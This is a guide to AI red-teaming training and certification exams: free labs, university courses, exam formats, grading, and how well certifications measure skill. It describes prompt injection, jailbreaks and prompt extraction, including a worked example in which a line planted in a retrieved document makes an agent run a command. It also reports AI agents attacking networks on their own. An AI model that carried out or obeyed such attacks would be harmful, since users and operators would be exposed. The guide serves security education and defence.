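Crucible covers more kinds of attack on models than most free labs. Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible* lists eight categories, including altering images and audio, stealing a model by querying it, and reconstructing training data. CyberSecTools' product directory entry, *Dreadnode Crucible*, reported more than 65 challenges in June 2026.

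Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 Crucible users at 30 language-model challenges. Only 1.97% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. About 41% of users never solved any. One user made more than a sixth of all the attempts, so the success rate per attempt is a poor guide to how a typical learner performs.

The same study found that people solved 69.5% of challenges when they used automation at some point and 47.6% when they worked only by hand. This is a reason to learn some scripting, but it doesn't prove that scripts caused the difference, because people who automate may be more skilled to begin with. The study also counted any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the automated group was bound to include the most persistent users.

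Microsoft's free material comes closest to a complete introductory course. Its *AI Red Teaming 101* series has ten videos on how models work, direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks spread over several messages, defences, and automated testing with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool. According to a Coconote transcript of the first episode, the series is the introductory part of the training that Microsoft teaches in full at Black Hat.

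The 12 labs in Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* accompany the videos. Learners extract passwords and secret words, plant instructions in a mock web page, and steer a model towards forbidden content over a long conversation. This content ranges from swearing about inflation to instructions for making a petrol bomb or a biological toxin. The labs therefore cover requests for help with weapons, which are missing from the outlines of the four paid courses.

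They also show why the subject is hard to learn without a teacher, since learners at home have to judge for themselves whether they have succeeded. Anyone can recognise swearing, but few security testers could tell whether instructions for making a toxin were accurate.

GitHub's Secure Code Game includes a free lab on attacking AI agents. Its fourth season, described in *Hack the AI agent*, gives players an intentionally vulnerable assistant that runs commands on a computer. Over five levels, the assistant gains access to a simulated web, MCP servers, stored memory and finally a team of six agents. Players win by reading a protected file. GitHub estimates that the season takes about two hours and requires no coding experience. The third season, described in *A free hands-on course on AI security*, also teaches defense by having players attack an application and then repair it.

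TryHackMe's path is broader and more carefully sequenced. It has five modules based on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and seven of its 25 rooms (lessons) are challenges. In the supply chain module, learners check model files for tampering. By July 2026 the company had added a certification, AI1, which TryHackMe's *Become the AI security hire every org needs* describes as 13 practical scenarios in attack and defence. PentesterLab, another training company, has 58 exercises. According to its *AI Security*, they start with a model with no safeguards and extend to RAG, MCP and multi-agent systems.

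NVIDIA's course, Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning, is a better choice for learning to attack models. NVIDIA (2024) describes it as the self-guided version of a two-day class it taught with Dreadnode. The class covered evasion, poisoning, model theft and training data reconstruction, then applied many of the same ideas to language models. The course is not free, but costs far less than a certification course.

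| Training | Available since | Cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf (ITWeb) | July 2023 or earlier | Free | Running in May, with a million players so far |
| Crucible (CyberSecTools) | February 2024 or earlier | Free | More than 65 challenges in June |
| Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning (NVIDIA (2026)) | 2024 or earlier | $90 | Eight-hour course in the May catalogue |
| Web LLM labs (PortSwigger) | January 2025 or earlier | Free | Four labs |
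| AI Red Teaming 101 and its labs (Microsoft) | July 2025 for the videos | Free, but the labs need the learner's own Azure account | Ten videos and 12 labs |
| AI Security path (TryHackMe) | April 2026 | Some free rooms; the path is included in business subscriptions | 25 rooms |
| Secure Code Game, season 4 (GitHub) | 2026 | Free, within usage limits | Five levels |

Learn Prompting, a training company, offers a free seven-day email course and a practice site based on its HackAPrompt competition. It also sells a six-week live class and an exam called AIRTA+, whose certificate is valid for two years. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* says the exam's badge will show recruiters that the holder is in the top 1% of AI red teaming experts, but gives no evidence for the figure.

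Free labs can be valuable to the companies that run them. Lakera, for example, has published datasets of attacks collected from Gandalf's players and sells a product that defends against such attacks. Learners should not paste a client's confidential text into a public lab.

Lakera's newer version of the game launched on 20 August 2025 and has players attack a range of AI applications instead of a single guarded password, according to *Lakera Gandalf* by anorak001, who tested the new version, Agent Breaker, before release.

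### University courses

University courses are most useful for people who want to know how AI applications work before they attack one. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students compare models and build applications before the security unit. One application is an agent that looks up database records, and in its first version, anyone who can talk to the agent can make it delete data. Students then work with a safer version that can run only one kind of query and accepts only letters and digits in a username, restrictions that work even if an attacker completely fools the model.

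The security unit follows the OWASP list. Students practise on PortSwigger's labs, then use exercises written for the course to jailbreak models and extract their hidden instructions. In the last exercise, which combines several weaknesses, students receive an agent with one tool for searching documents and another for running commands on a computer. The agent repeatedly writes down an action, receives the result as text and decides what to do next.

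In Feng and Baker-Robinson's example, someone has added a line to a document about a Pokémon character, using the same format the agent uses for its own actions. When a user asks an innocent question about the character, the agent retrieves the document, treats the planted line as its own next step and runs the command. The demonstration only fetches a university web page, but a real attacker could choose a far more harmful command. Students can trace the failure to two design decisions, since the application neither checks the retrieved text nor limits what the command tool may do.

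This explains indirect prompt injection more thoroughly than most games do, because students see the code on both sides of the mistake. However, the course does not train penetration testers. The rest of it covers using language models for security work, such as analysing malware and finding bugs.

Other universities teach the subject through the mathematics of machine learning. The University of Idaho's *CS 487/587 Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vakanski, 2024) has run in various years since 2020. It covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, as well as defences, and concentrates on neural networks. It overlaps heavily with the mathematical half of Hack The Box's path and is better suited to people who will test fraud detectors or image classifiers than to people who will test chatbots.

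Some university material is open to outsiders. Loyola Marymount University has put notes on language-model security online, with exercises and a discussion of the OWASP risks. Macquarie University's five-module Coursera course covers adversarial inputs, poisoned data and defences, and leads to a certificate.

### Short instructor-led classes

In live classes of about two days, learners can ask an instructor for help when a lab doesn't work as expected. Antisyphon Training's *Attacking, Defending, and Leveraging AI-LLM Systems* is a 16-hour class that next runs on 16 and 17 February 2027 and costs from $825 to $2,745. The instructors work for Black Hills Information Security, and students need no background in AI. The nine topics include attacks on models and RAG systems, defensive filters, and the use of AI in security work, so each topic gets less than two hours on average. Students need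 their own accounts with OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud service, and they receive a certificate of completion.

Microsoft's Black Hat class has a wider scope than its free videos. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* (2025) covers conventional software flaws, weaknesses specific to AI, and harmful output. Students also examine real vulnerabilities from Microsoft's products and how the company fixed them, which few other trainers could offer. The certificate, issued in April 2025, never expires, although the techniques it covers will become outdated.

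Short classes can easily contain too much. NVIDIA's first Black Hat class packed more than 20 programming notebooks and 200 slides into two days, and NVIDIA (2023) admitted afterwards, "It was a lot." Attendees took the material home to continue at their own pace. The $90 course may therefore be better value than a classroom place for people who already know some machine learning, though beginners would probably benefit more from an instructor.

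### How free and paid training compare

Together, the free labs cover most of the attack topics in the paid syllabuses, including MCP, agents and adversarial machine learning. They are much weaker on the rest of a tester's work. A learner could finish all of them without agreeing a scope with a client, measuring how reliably an attack works or writing a report. The labs also offer nothing like OffSec's final exercise against a whole company network.

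Paid courses such as Hack The Box's also arrange lessons in order, whereas someone relying on free labs has to choose from a long and uneven list. In Executive Offense's *Free AI Security Labs Update!* in July 2026, Jason Haddix, who sells a course on attacking AI, counted 71 free labs, up from 23 when he first published his collection. He recommends starting with an easy game such as Gandalf, then practising one family of techniques at a time, moving on to agents, learning to automate tests, and finally trying competitions and bug bounties. This order is sensible, but it leaves out conventional web security, which a beginner would need before attempting the harder PortSwigger labs.

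Realism varies more between individual labs than between free and paid ones. Many free labs use live models. LRQA's *BloreBank Chatbot*, a free ten-level game modelled on Gandalf, draws on situations the company has encountered in its work. But a lab tells learners that a weakness exists and usually what to try to obtain. A tester on the insurer's site would know neither, and might spend most of a week confirming that an attack did not work.

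Free training is weakest as proof of skill. Bloggers have published solutions to all four PortSwigger labs and the first seven levels of Gandalf, so finishing them proves almost nothing to an employer. A signed token from Crucible shows that someone captured the flag, but not how much help they had. To give practice more weight, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched weekly challenges on 25 June 2025 that lead to shareable credentials. McDermott's *Proving Ground*, the company's announcement, supports the claim that employers respect these credentials by quoting an anonymous member of its online community.

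A learner without a certification would do better to show an employer original work. A clear report on a weakness the learner found in their own copy of an open-source AI application would demonstrate the testing and writing that most labs omit. An accepted bug bounty submission would be stronger evidence, because the company has confirmed the flaw.

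## How the exams work, according to their published rules

Certification exams are supposed to be stronger proof of skill than completed labs, and their formats differ widely. CompTIA gives candidates an hour to answer up to 60 questions, whereas Hack The Box gives them a week to attack a simulated company and write a report.

Three other exams are useful for comparison. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, runs the Certified AI Security Professional (CAISP), which covers defence as well as attack. TCM Security's *Practical AI Pentest Associate* describes an entry-level exam, the PAPA, in which candidates test one application built around an AI agent. TryHackMe's *AI1 Exam Guide* sets out the format of the company's new certification.

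Some details come from people who took the exams. m8sec and Sapariya describe the SecOps Group's C-AI/MLPen. *Retex*, by Belt, is a penetration tester's account of passing Hack The Box's COAE.

### The formats compared

A dash in the table means that the provider's exam page or the candidates' accounts do not settle the point.

| Exam | Time and tasks | Supervision | Permitted aids | Report | Pass mark |
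|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI (OffSec) | 24 hours; eight scored machines | Proctored | Open book, any tools; AI encouraged | Yes, within a further 24 hours | 75 out of 100 |
| COAE (Hack The Box) | Seven days; a simulated company | None, according to Belt | — | Yes | A minimum number of points, plus the report |
| GAIPT (GIAC) | Probably two to five hours; tasks on virtual machines | Proctored, online or at a test centre | Open book | None mentioned | — |
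| COASP (EC-Council) | Six hours; 70 questions, some practical | Remote proctoring available | — | None mentioned | 60–85% or 70–80%, depending on the page |
| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | 60 minutes; up to 60 questions, some practical | — | — | None mentioned | 600 on a scale of 100–900 |
| C-AI/MLPen (SecOps Group) | About four hours; eight AI models | — | — | No | 60% |
| CAISP (Practical DevSecOps) | Six hours; five challenges | — | Chatbots banned | Yes, within a further 24 hours | 80% |
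| PAPA (TCM Security) | Two days; one application | No proctor, but monitored network traffic | Any tools; candidates must disclose AI use | Yes, within a further two days | Exploit the application and report on it |
| AI1 (TryHackMe) | 48-hour window; 13 scenarios | None | — | Written answers only | 70% |

Learn Prompting's two exams, the associate AIRTA+ and the professional AIRTP+, are not in the table because their sales pages describe the skills assessed but not the length, tasks, supervision or pass mark. Candidates for the professional exam place an order first, and Learn Prompting then contacts them to arrange a slot. It would be sensible to ask for the rules before paying for either exam.

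### An OSAI attempt, step by step

OffSec made OSAI exam dates available from 15 July 2026. Candidates log in 15 minutes early, complete identity checks with a proctor and keep the supervision software open until they finish. They may eat and take breaks, but the 24-hour clock keeps running. OffSec extends the time only for faults on its side, so it expects candidates to have a backup internet connection and a plan for power cuts.

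The exam network has ten machines. Two are reachable from outside, and each starts a chain of three. The candidate takes over the first machine, uses it to get into the internal network, and works through the other two. If the target were the travel insurer, one chain might run from the public chatbot to the server that holds its document store, and then to an ordinary file server with a badly protected administrator password.

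Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages user accounts across a Windows network. Candidates can reach a standalone machine with an AI weakness once they get inside by either route. OffSec includes the remaining two machines for realism. They have no deliberate weaknesses and are worth no points, so a candidate who doesn't recognise them could waste hours on them.

Of the other eight machines, those with an AI weakness, including the standalone machine, are worth 15 points each. Those with a traditional weakness are worth 10 each, and the domain controller is worth 5.

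OffSec does not say how many machines of each type are in the chains, but the total reveals it. The standalone machine and the controller account for 20 of the 100 points, which leaves 80 for the six machines in the chains. If *a* of those six have AI weaknesses, then:

15*a* + 10(6 − *a*) = 80

The solution is *a* = 4, so the chains contain four AI machines and two traditional ones. Adding the standalone machine makes five AI targets, worth 75 points in total, which is the pass mark. The two traditional machines and the controller are worth the other 25.

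An experienced network tester who ignored the AI targets could therefore score no more than 25. In principle, a candidate could pass on the AI targets alone, but may have to get through a traditional machine to reach the next AI one. The table shows what a candidate can miss and still pass, assuming full marks for the report.

| Targets missed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One AI target | 85 | Pass |
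| One AI target and the controller | 80 | Pass |
| One AI target and one traditional machine | 75 | Pass |
| Both traditional machines and the controller | 75 | Pass |
| One AI target, one traditional machine and the controller | 70 | Fail |
| Two AI targets | 70 | Fail |

Everyone who passes must therefore exploit at least four of the five AI targets.

Candidates also have to break in from outside twice, because one chain can't earn them enough points to pass. The most valuable chain possible would consist of three AI machines, worth 45 points in total. Adding the standalone machine and the controller brings the score to 65, which is 10 short of a pass. If OffSec has split the AI machines evenly, each chain is worth 40 points, and one chain plus the standalone machine and the controller scores only 60. Candidates can submit the controller's flag only once, even if they reach it by both routes.

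Candidates have 24 hours for eight scored machines, an average of only three hours each if they take no breaks. Seven hours of sleeping and eating reduces the average to just over two. Someone stuck on the first machine of the second chain may do better to attack the standalone machine first, since either chain gives access to it.

### The other practical exams

Hack The Box gives COAE candidates much more time, but the seven days probably include writing the report. The general rules in Hack The Box's *Academy Certifications* set one deadline for both the attack and the upload of the report. Candidates must also complete every part of the learning path before starting the exam. Belt recommends planning the week in advance and points out that the company allows ten days for its other expert-level exams.

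SysReptor's *HTB COAE Report* (2026), a template for the exam report, has space for seven flags on three hosts. In the assignment it describes, candidates not only break into systems but also look for safety risks and ways to misuse the fictional company's AI products, including anything that could harm its users. Unverified scanner results and purely theoretical attacks are out of scope, as they often are in commercial work.

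TCM Security's PAPA has no flags. Candidates have two days to attack one application and two more to write a report, which has to show that they succeeded. Without flags, an exam can give credit for findings that don't reveal a secret string, but someone has to judge each report.

The CAISP exam gives candidates six hours to solve five challenges similar to those in the course. Practical DevSecOps gives partial credit, and the pass mark is 80%. If the challenges carry equal weight, a candidate can pass by solving four completely or by earning 80% on each of the five.

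8kSec's *Certified Advanced AI Security Researcher* describes a practical exam with the same timetable as OffSec's, 24 hours for the attack and 24 for the report. The exam covers AI agents, language models and other machine-learning systems.

The C-AI/MLPen is much shorter, and candidates submit only secret keys. m8sec reports four hours for eight models, and Sapariya reports four and a quarter hours. Both mention six of the eight keys as the target, although the pass mark is 60%. Five keys (62.5%) would be enough if all carried equal weight, but 1337, a third candidate, reports in *Certified AI/ML Pentester* that the questions have different weights and that some offer hints. Six keys is therefore a sensible target rather than the formal requirement.

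The same candidate lost a sixth of the four-hour exam, about 40 minutes, to a connection error.

TryHackMe's AI1 gives candidates 48 hours, but the company expects the work to take six to eight. The exam's four sections cover threat modelling, prompt injection, the supply chain and data poisoning. All the tools run in a browser, so candidates don't lose time setting up a computer.

### Exams built around questions

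The COASP exam is probably mostly multiple-choice, although EC-Council calls the credential hands-on. *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, a course page from the training partner Phoenix TS, lists 65 multiple-choice questions and five performance-based ones, in which candidates carry out a task. If all 70 questions carried equal weight, a candidate could score 93% without attempting any of the practical tasks. EC-Council may well give those tasks more weight, so candidates should find out before deciding how to divide their six hours.

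The pass mark is also uncertain. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, on the company's certification site, gives a range of 60% to 85%, whereas its training site gives 70% to 80%. According to the certification site, the pass mark varies because EC-Council uses several versions of the exam. It rates the difficulty of every question and sets a higher pass mark for versions with easier questions. If all questions count equally, a candidate would need 42 correct answers at 60% and 60 at 85%. Candidates can't know which version they will get, so the safe target is 85%.

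To apply, candidates need either two years' experience in information security or official EC-Council training. The company says everyone takes the same exam, however they prepared.

SecAI+ allows about a minute per question, and some of its questions are practical tasks that will take longer. CompTIA's pass mark of 600 needs some interpretation. The scale starts at 100 and ends at 900, so 600 is 62.5% of the way up:

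(600 − 100) ÷ (900 − 100) = 0.625

A scaled score need not rise evenly with the number of correct answers, so passing doesn't necessarily require getting 62.5% of them right. The exam page does not mention supervision, but a marketing executive at a training company told CompTIA (2026) that he took the trial version at a testing centre in October 2025.

GIAC's announcement of the forthcoming GAIPT emphasises CyberLive, a format in which candidates work on virtual machines with real security tools. A proctor supervises the exam online or at a test centre. Candidates have 120 days to take the exam once GIAC activates it. The announcement does not give the exam's length, number of questions or pass mark.

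Other GIAC exams suggest what to expect from the GAIPT. GIAC's practitioner exams, which include the GAIPT, are open book and last two to five hours. Candidates can find the exact pass mark in their GIAC accounts after they get an exam attempt. GIAC says the trial version of the GOAA, its exam on attacking with AI, lasted two hours and combined multiple-choice questions with CyberLive tasks.

The GAIPT will probably also mix multiple-choice questions with practical tasks, even though GIAC describes CyberLive as replacing multiple-choice testing. GIAC uses the same description for its web penetration testing exam, the GWAPT, which has 82 questions in three hours and a pass mark of 71%. Candidates have an average of just over two minutes per question, so most questions can't be substantial practical tasks.

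### Whether candidates may use AI

OffSec built the OSAI for people who use AI throughout, from the first reconnaissance to moving between machines, and warns that candidates who don't use it will probably find the exam "extremely challenging". Candidates may use any notes, websites and tools, but they can't get help from other people. They also can't download software or source code from the exam network, except for material they need to process on their own computers, such as password hashes (scrambled passwords they try to recover).

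OffSec usually takes the opposite position. IT Pro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported restrictions on chatbots in the OSCP and several other exams. The company said the OSCP tests people's skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, "not in automating the process". As of March 2026, OffSec's general policy still banned chatbots from every exam except the OSEE, which covers advanced exploitation.

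The policy gives several reasons for the ban: a chatbot is capable enough to resemble help from another person, candidates might rely on it instead of applying their own method, and pasting exam material into it discloses that material to an outside company. The disclosure risk applies just as much to the OSAI, so OffSec has evidently accepted it there. A candidate who read only the general policy could give up help that the OSAI exam assumes they have.

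OffSec doesn't require or supply a particular model for the OSAI. Candidates choose their own, so some will have a much better assistant than others.

Practical DevSecOps, by contrast, bans candidates from using chatbots for help in the CAISP exam. The exam requires them to attack chatbots, so they can send messages to the target, but they can't ask another model what to send.

TCM Security allows candidates to use AI in its exams under conditions set out in *AI Tools and Certification Exams*. Candidates must report where, why and how they used it, and their work must show their own understanding. They may not have AI generate their answers. In the company's example, a candidate asks a model to pick out suspicious events in computer logs, then checks the results against a timeline built by hand. TCM argues that a complete ban would make its exams less like real work, while unrestricted use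 would undermine the purpose of a certification.

The three providers would treat the same use of AI differently. Suppose a candidate has to hide an instruction in a receipt so that an insurer's chatbot follows it, and asks a model to suggest ten wordings. OffSec would encourage this and expect the prompts in the report. TCM would probably accept it if the candidate disclosed the help and could explain why the successful wording worked. Practical DevSecOps would forbid it. Letting an AI agent find the weakness, exploit it and write the report on its own would clearly break TCM's rule too.

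Bans and disclosure rules are hard to enforce when people take exams at home. According to Practical DevSecOps' course page, *Certified AI Security Professional (CAISP)*, candidates can take the exam at home or in the office. TCM monitors traffic inside the exam environment, but that would not reveal a chatbot running on a second computer, so its disclosure rule depends partly on candidates' honesty. OffSec has less to police in the OSAI because its proctors can concentrate on catching help from other people.

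OffSec's *Academic Policy* allows the company to revoke all of an offender's OffSec certifications and ban the offender for life from its courses and exams.

Other providers' rules on AI assistance are less clear. Hack The Box's general exam rules do not mention it. GIAC's exams are open book, but permission to consult notes may not cover chatbots. Candidates who guess wrong could lose the credential, so it is safer to ask the provider before the exam.

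### How examiners mark reports

In the OSAI exam, as in the OSCP, OffSec can reduce the points for a target to zero if the report documents the attack poorly, even if the candidate submitted the flag. The report must include every step, command and script, with the resulting output and screenshots. Candidates who use someone else's code must link to it or include a copy, and explain what they changed.

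The report template from OffSec (2026) applies the same standard to AI assistance. Candidates should record their prompts, their exchanges with models and any attack material that AI helped produce. The template begins with a summary for managers, who may never read the technical part.

A documentation error can make a candidate fail. A candidate who exploits all five AI targets and nothing else has 75 points, but if they forget to record the prompts used on one target and the examiner gives no points for it, their score falls to 60, which is a fail. With both traditional machines as well, the same error would reduce the score from 95 to 80, which still passes. Candidates close to the pass mark may gain more from checking their screenshots before the exam network closes than from starting on another machine.

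OffSec does not request or accept missing evidence after submission, although it may occasionally ask a candidate to clarify something. Late reports fail automatically. A report in the wrong file format receives no score.

OffSec wants reports detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat each attack by copying and pasting. Copying works well for attacks on ordinary software, but a prompt that worked for the candidate may fail for the reader. Candidates can protect themselves by recording how many attempts they made and including a screenshot of the one that worked. OffSec's template does not ask for a success rate, though a client would want one.

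The template for Hack The Box's exam requires more advice for the client than OffSec's. In SysReptor's version, each finding has a severity score, an explanation of the cause and impact, and a detailed walkthrough. The template also includes short-, medium- and long-term fixes. For the planted receipt, those might be turning off automatic refunds, then requiring human approval, and finally redesigning the chatbot so that text from documents can't trigger payments. OffSec's template has no heading for fixes. Candidates can add one or use their own template, but the marking instructions focus on proving and reproducing the attack.

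Belt has seen technically strong people lose marks on similar certifications only because of their writing, and recommends practising report writing before the exam. Under Hack The Box's general rules, even a candidate who hasn't collected enough points should submit a report, because it is required for a second attempt. Those who fail receive feedback and have 14 days to start again.

Results take longer when people read the reports. OffSec promises a result within ten business days, and Hack The Box allows up to 20. TryHackMe marks the technical parts of the AI1 automatically and gives those results at once. It uses AI-assisted grading for written answers, such as plans to reduce a risk, and returns the marks within 24 to 48 hours. TryHackMe does not explain in its guide how much of this grading a person checks. This matters in borderline cases because different models can give considerably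 different assessments of the same material, as Mulla and colleagues found with practice sessions on Crucible.

### Misleading comparisons and a shared exam code

Comparison pages from rival companies are an unreliable guide to exam formats. Mukherjee's *CAISP vs. OSAI Certification Comparison Guide* calls the OSAI a 48-hour continuous engagement. Practical DevSecOps, which sells the competing CAISP, published the guide and updated it on 29 October 2026, more than three months after OSAI exam dates opened. The 48-hour figure may come from OffSec's abandoned plan for an exam of that length. It could also combine the 24 hours for the attack with the 24 for the report, although the guide lists the CAISP's reporting time separately.

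The error affects Mukherjee's advice, which presents the OSAI as a test of endurance and recommends it to people who can commit to 48 hours. Someone with a full-time job might reject it for that reason, even though the attack lasts 24 hours. The guide also says the CAISP exam is proctored, but the company's exam rules do not mention proctoring.

OffSec's course for the OSAI is called AI-300, which is also the code for an unrelated Microsoft exam. Searching for "OSAI" is safer, especially before buying practice material.

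## What a pass can and cannot show about skill

An employer looking at a certificate wants to know whether its holder can do the job. The travel insurer, for instance, would want to know whether that person could test its chatbot and find the weaknesses that matter. Measurement specialists call how well an exam result supports such a conclusion its validity. They ask whether the exam's content matches the job, and whether people who pass perform better at work than people who fail. They also examine reliability, which is whether the same person would get the same result on another day.

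### What providers publish about their exams

Certifiers usually match an exam to a job by surveying people who do the job. According to GIAC's *Why a Job Task Analysis is the Foundation of Every Great Certification*, practising specialists rate the importance, criticality and frequency of each proposed exam objective, and GIAC builds the exam outline from their ratings. Some of these specialists later take part in trial exams, or in panels that review questions and set standards.

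This method is sound, but it probably works less well for AI penetration testing, which few people have done for long. The specialists also rate objectives GIAC has proposed, so they may not notice a missing one, such as measuring how often a prompt attack works.

CompTIA's *Where AI and cybersecurity converge* credits more than 400 experts with developing SecAI+, but does not explain what they did. EC-Council varies its pass mark, which should make the different versions of its exam more comparable. OffSec, Hack The Box, the SecOps Group, Practical DevSecOps, TCM Security, TryHackMe and Learn Prompting do not appear to publish a job analysis or a psychometric review (a statistical check of the questions and marking) for their AI exams. No provider appears to publish a pass rate or a measure of reliability for any of these exams.

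Accreditation offers some outside assurance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, sets requirements for organisations that certify people, including on impartiality, security, appeals and the certifier's relationship to training. That relationship matters here because most of these companies sell both the course and the exam. The new edition also adds requirements on using AI in certification, which TryHackMe's AI-assisted grading would have to meet if the company sought accreditation. Accredited certifiers have 36 months to adopt the new edition, according to the accreditation body IAS (2026).

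GIAC holds ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation as an organisation, but its accreditation page does not list the certifications covered, so candidates would need to ask whether GAIPT is included. There is no clear public sign that the other AI exams are accredited. Accreditation shows that a certifier follows proper procedures, not that the people it certifies do better work.

GIAC states that each of its certifications confirms a holder's "likelihood of success in a real-world work environment". To support that claim, it would need to compare how people who passed and people who failed later perform at work. GIAC's catalogue gives figures such as 72% "more efficient and productive", but these appear to be holders' opinions of themselves. No provider appears to have published a comparison of actual performance.

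### Repeated attempts and reliability

The variability of language models makes reliability harder to achieve. Suppose an attack on an exam chatbot works one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An exam that allows unlimited retries rewards persistence as well as skill. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each try, a candidate who gives up after five tries has a 41% chance of success, while one who makes 20 tries has an 88% chance. That is not much worse than the result for an attack that works half the time, which is almost certain to succeed within 20 tries. Persistence is useful in the job, and a real attacker may need only one success. But a flag doesn't record how many attempts it took, so a pass doesn't show whether the candidate's attack was mediocre or good.

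Limiting candidates to three tries would separate the two attacks much more clearly, with pass rates of 27% and 88%. But the candidate with the better attack would still fail one time in eight through bad luck. Examiners could avoid this by asking candidates to run an attack a fixed number of times and report the success rate.

An experiment with AI agents shows the same effect. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave models 70 challenges from Crucible, Dreadnode's practice platform, and generally let them attempt each one ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56% of the challenges at least once, but only 34.3% of its attempts succeeded, so it would have looked much weaker with a single attempt at each.

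### How many people who pass are competent

Even a fairly accurate exam passes some people it shouldn't. Suppose 30% of candidates are competent, and the exam passes 80% of them and 10% of the rest. Of 100 candidates, 24 competent people pass and so do seven others. The share of those passing who are competent is:

24 ÷ (24 + 7) ≈ 0.77

The result depends heavily on who takes the exam. If only 10% of candidates were competent, the same exam would pass eight competent people and nine others, so slightly more than half of certificate holders would be incompetent. Entry requirements can therefore make a certificate more informative even if the exam stays the same.

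Retakes make a pass less informative. If everyone who failed in the original example tried once more, with the same chances as before, 96% of the competent candidates would eventually pass, but so would 19% of the rest. The competent share of certificate holders would fall from 77% to 68%.

These figures are only illustrative, and a published pass rate would not be enough to replace them. The exam in the first example passes 31% of candidates, but a lottery could pass the same share regardless of skill. A low pass rate shows that an exam is hard to pass, but not necessarily that the skilled candidates are the ones who pass.

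### Certified professionals on a real network

One experiment allows a small comparison between certifications and performance. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each valid finding for severity and technical difficulty, with extra credit for exploiting a weakness instead of only confirming it.

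Five of the ten human participants held the OSCP, the model for many of the new AI exams. They came first, fourth, fifth, ninth and tenth among the humans. The person who came first also held seven more OffSec certifications and had studied the network before the others started. The OSCP holders' average score was 59, against 63 for the other five. These results don't support the idea that an OSCP holder will outperform a professional without one. But the group is far too small to show that the OSCP has no value, and the other five all held different security certifications.

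Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe certifications as reliable indicators of competence, citing employers' preferences and higher pay. That evidence shows that employers value certifications, but not that they are right to, because they may be relying on the certifications' untested reputation.

The study also shows how much a ranking depends on the marking scheme. The person whose findings had the highest total severity came third among the humans, because the score also included the difficulty of the attacks. A client worried about stolen data might have preferred that person to the winner. Exam designers also choose how to assign points, and a different choice could change who passes.

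### AI agents doing the same work

Lin and colleagues tested several AI agents on the same network. In their own system, ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other agents and checks their findings. They ran two versions of it and counted only the first ten hours of each run. The stronger version, which combined models from several developers, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The cheaper version, based on GPT-5, beat five professionals, but only 55% of its findings were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

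The stronger version of ARTEMIS cost about $59 an hour to run, roughly what the researchers estimate a US penetration tester earns, and the cheaper one cost $18 an hour. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. The test also differed from ordinary work, because commercial tests usually last one or two weeks and the university's IT staff knew about this one.

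In a follow-up, the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Exam candidates know that the examiners have planted weaknesses, and often know what they have to obtain, so an exam may remove some of the work that agents find hardest.

The models in that study are now old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests newer ones on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI reports that a later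 version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second range, which no earlier model had done.

In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) described agents as unreliable, with results that varied greatly between runs and difficulty sustaining long attacks. The newest results have made much of that assessment outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a range with stronger security and no planted route in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it without human help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

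Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes. That is less than a quarter of the time OffSec allows for the attack in its OSAI exam, though the two networks are different. The models also had advantages an exam candidate might not. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

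AI models may still fail against better-defended systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evading detection, and that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This limitation is little help to examiners, because an exam has to contain weaknesses that a candidate can exploit in the time available.

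Most of this evidence concerns conventional networks. For attacks on AI systems, the closest comparison is a 2025 study by Dawson and colleagues, in which the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 Crucible challenges. The models were best at prompt injection and much weaker at attacks on the underlying system. Newer models would probably do considerably better. No one appears to have published an agent's score on the OSAI, Hack The Box's COAE or any of the other AI exams, so it is unknown how much of these exams AI can complete alone.

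### Whether a pass measures the candidate or the tools

If an AI agent can do much of an exam, a pass may mainly show that the candidate had access to a good agent. Players are already having this argument about capture-the-flag competitions, where people solve security challenges to collect flags. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy. The organisers replied that they didn't need one because language models weren't much help. Afterwards, the researchers' own agent solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes.

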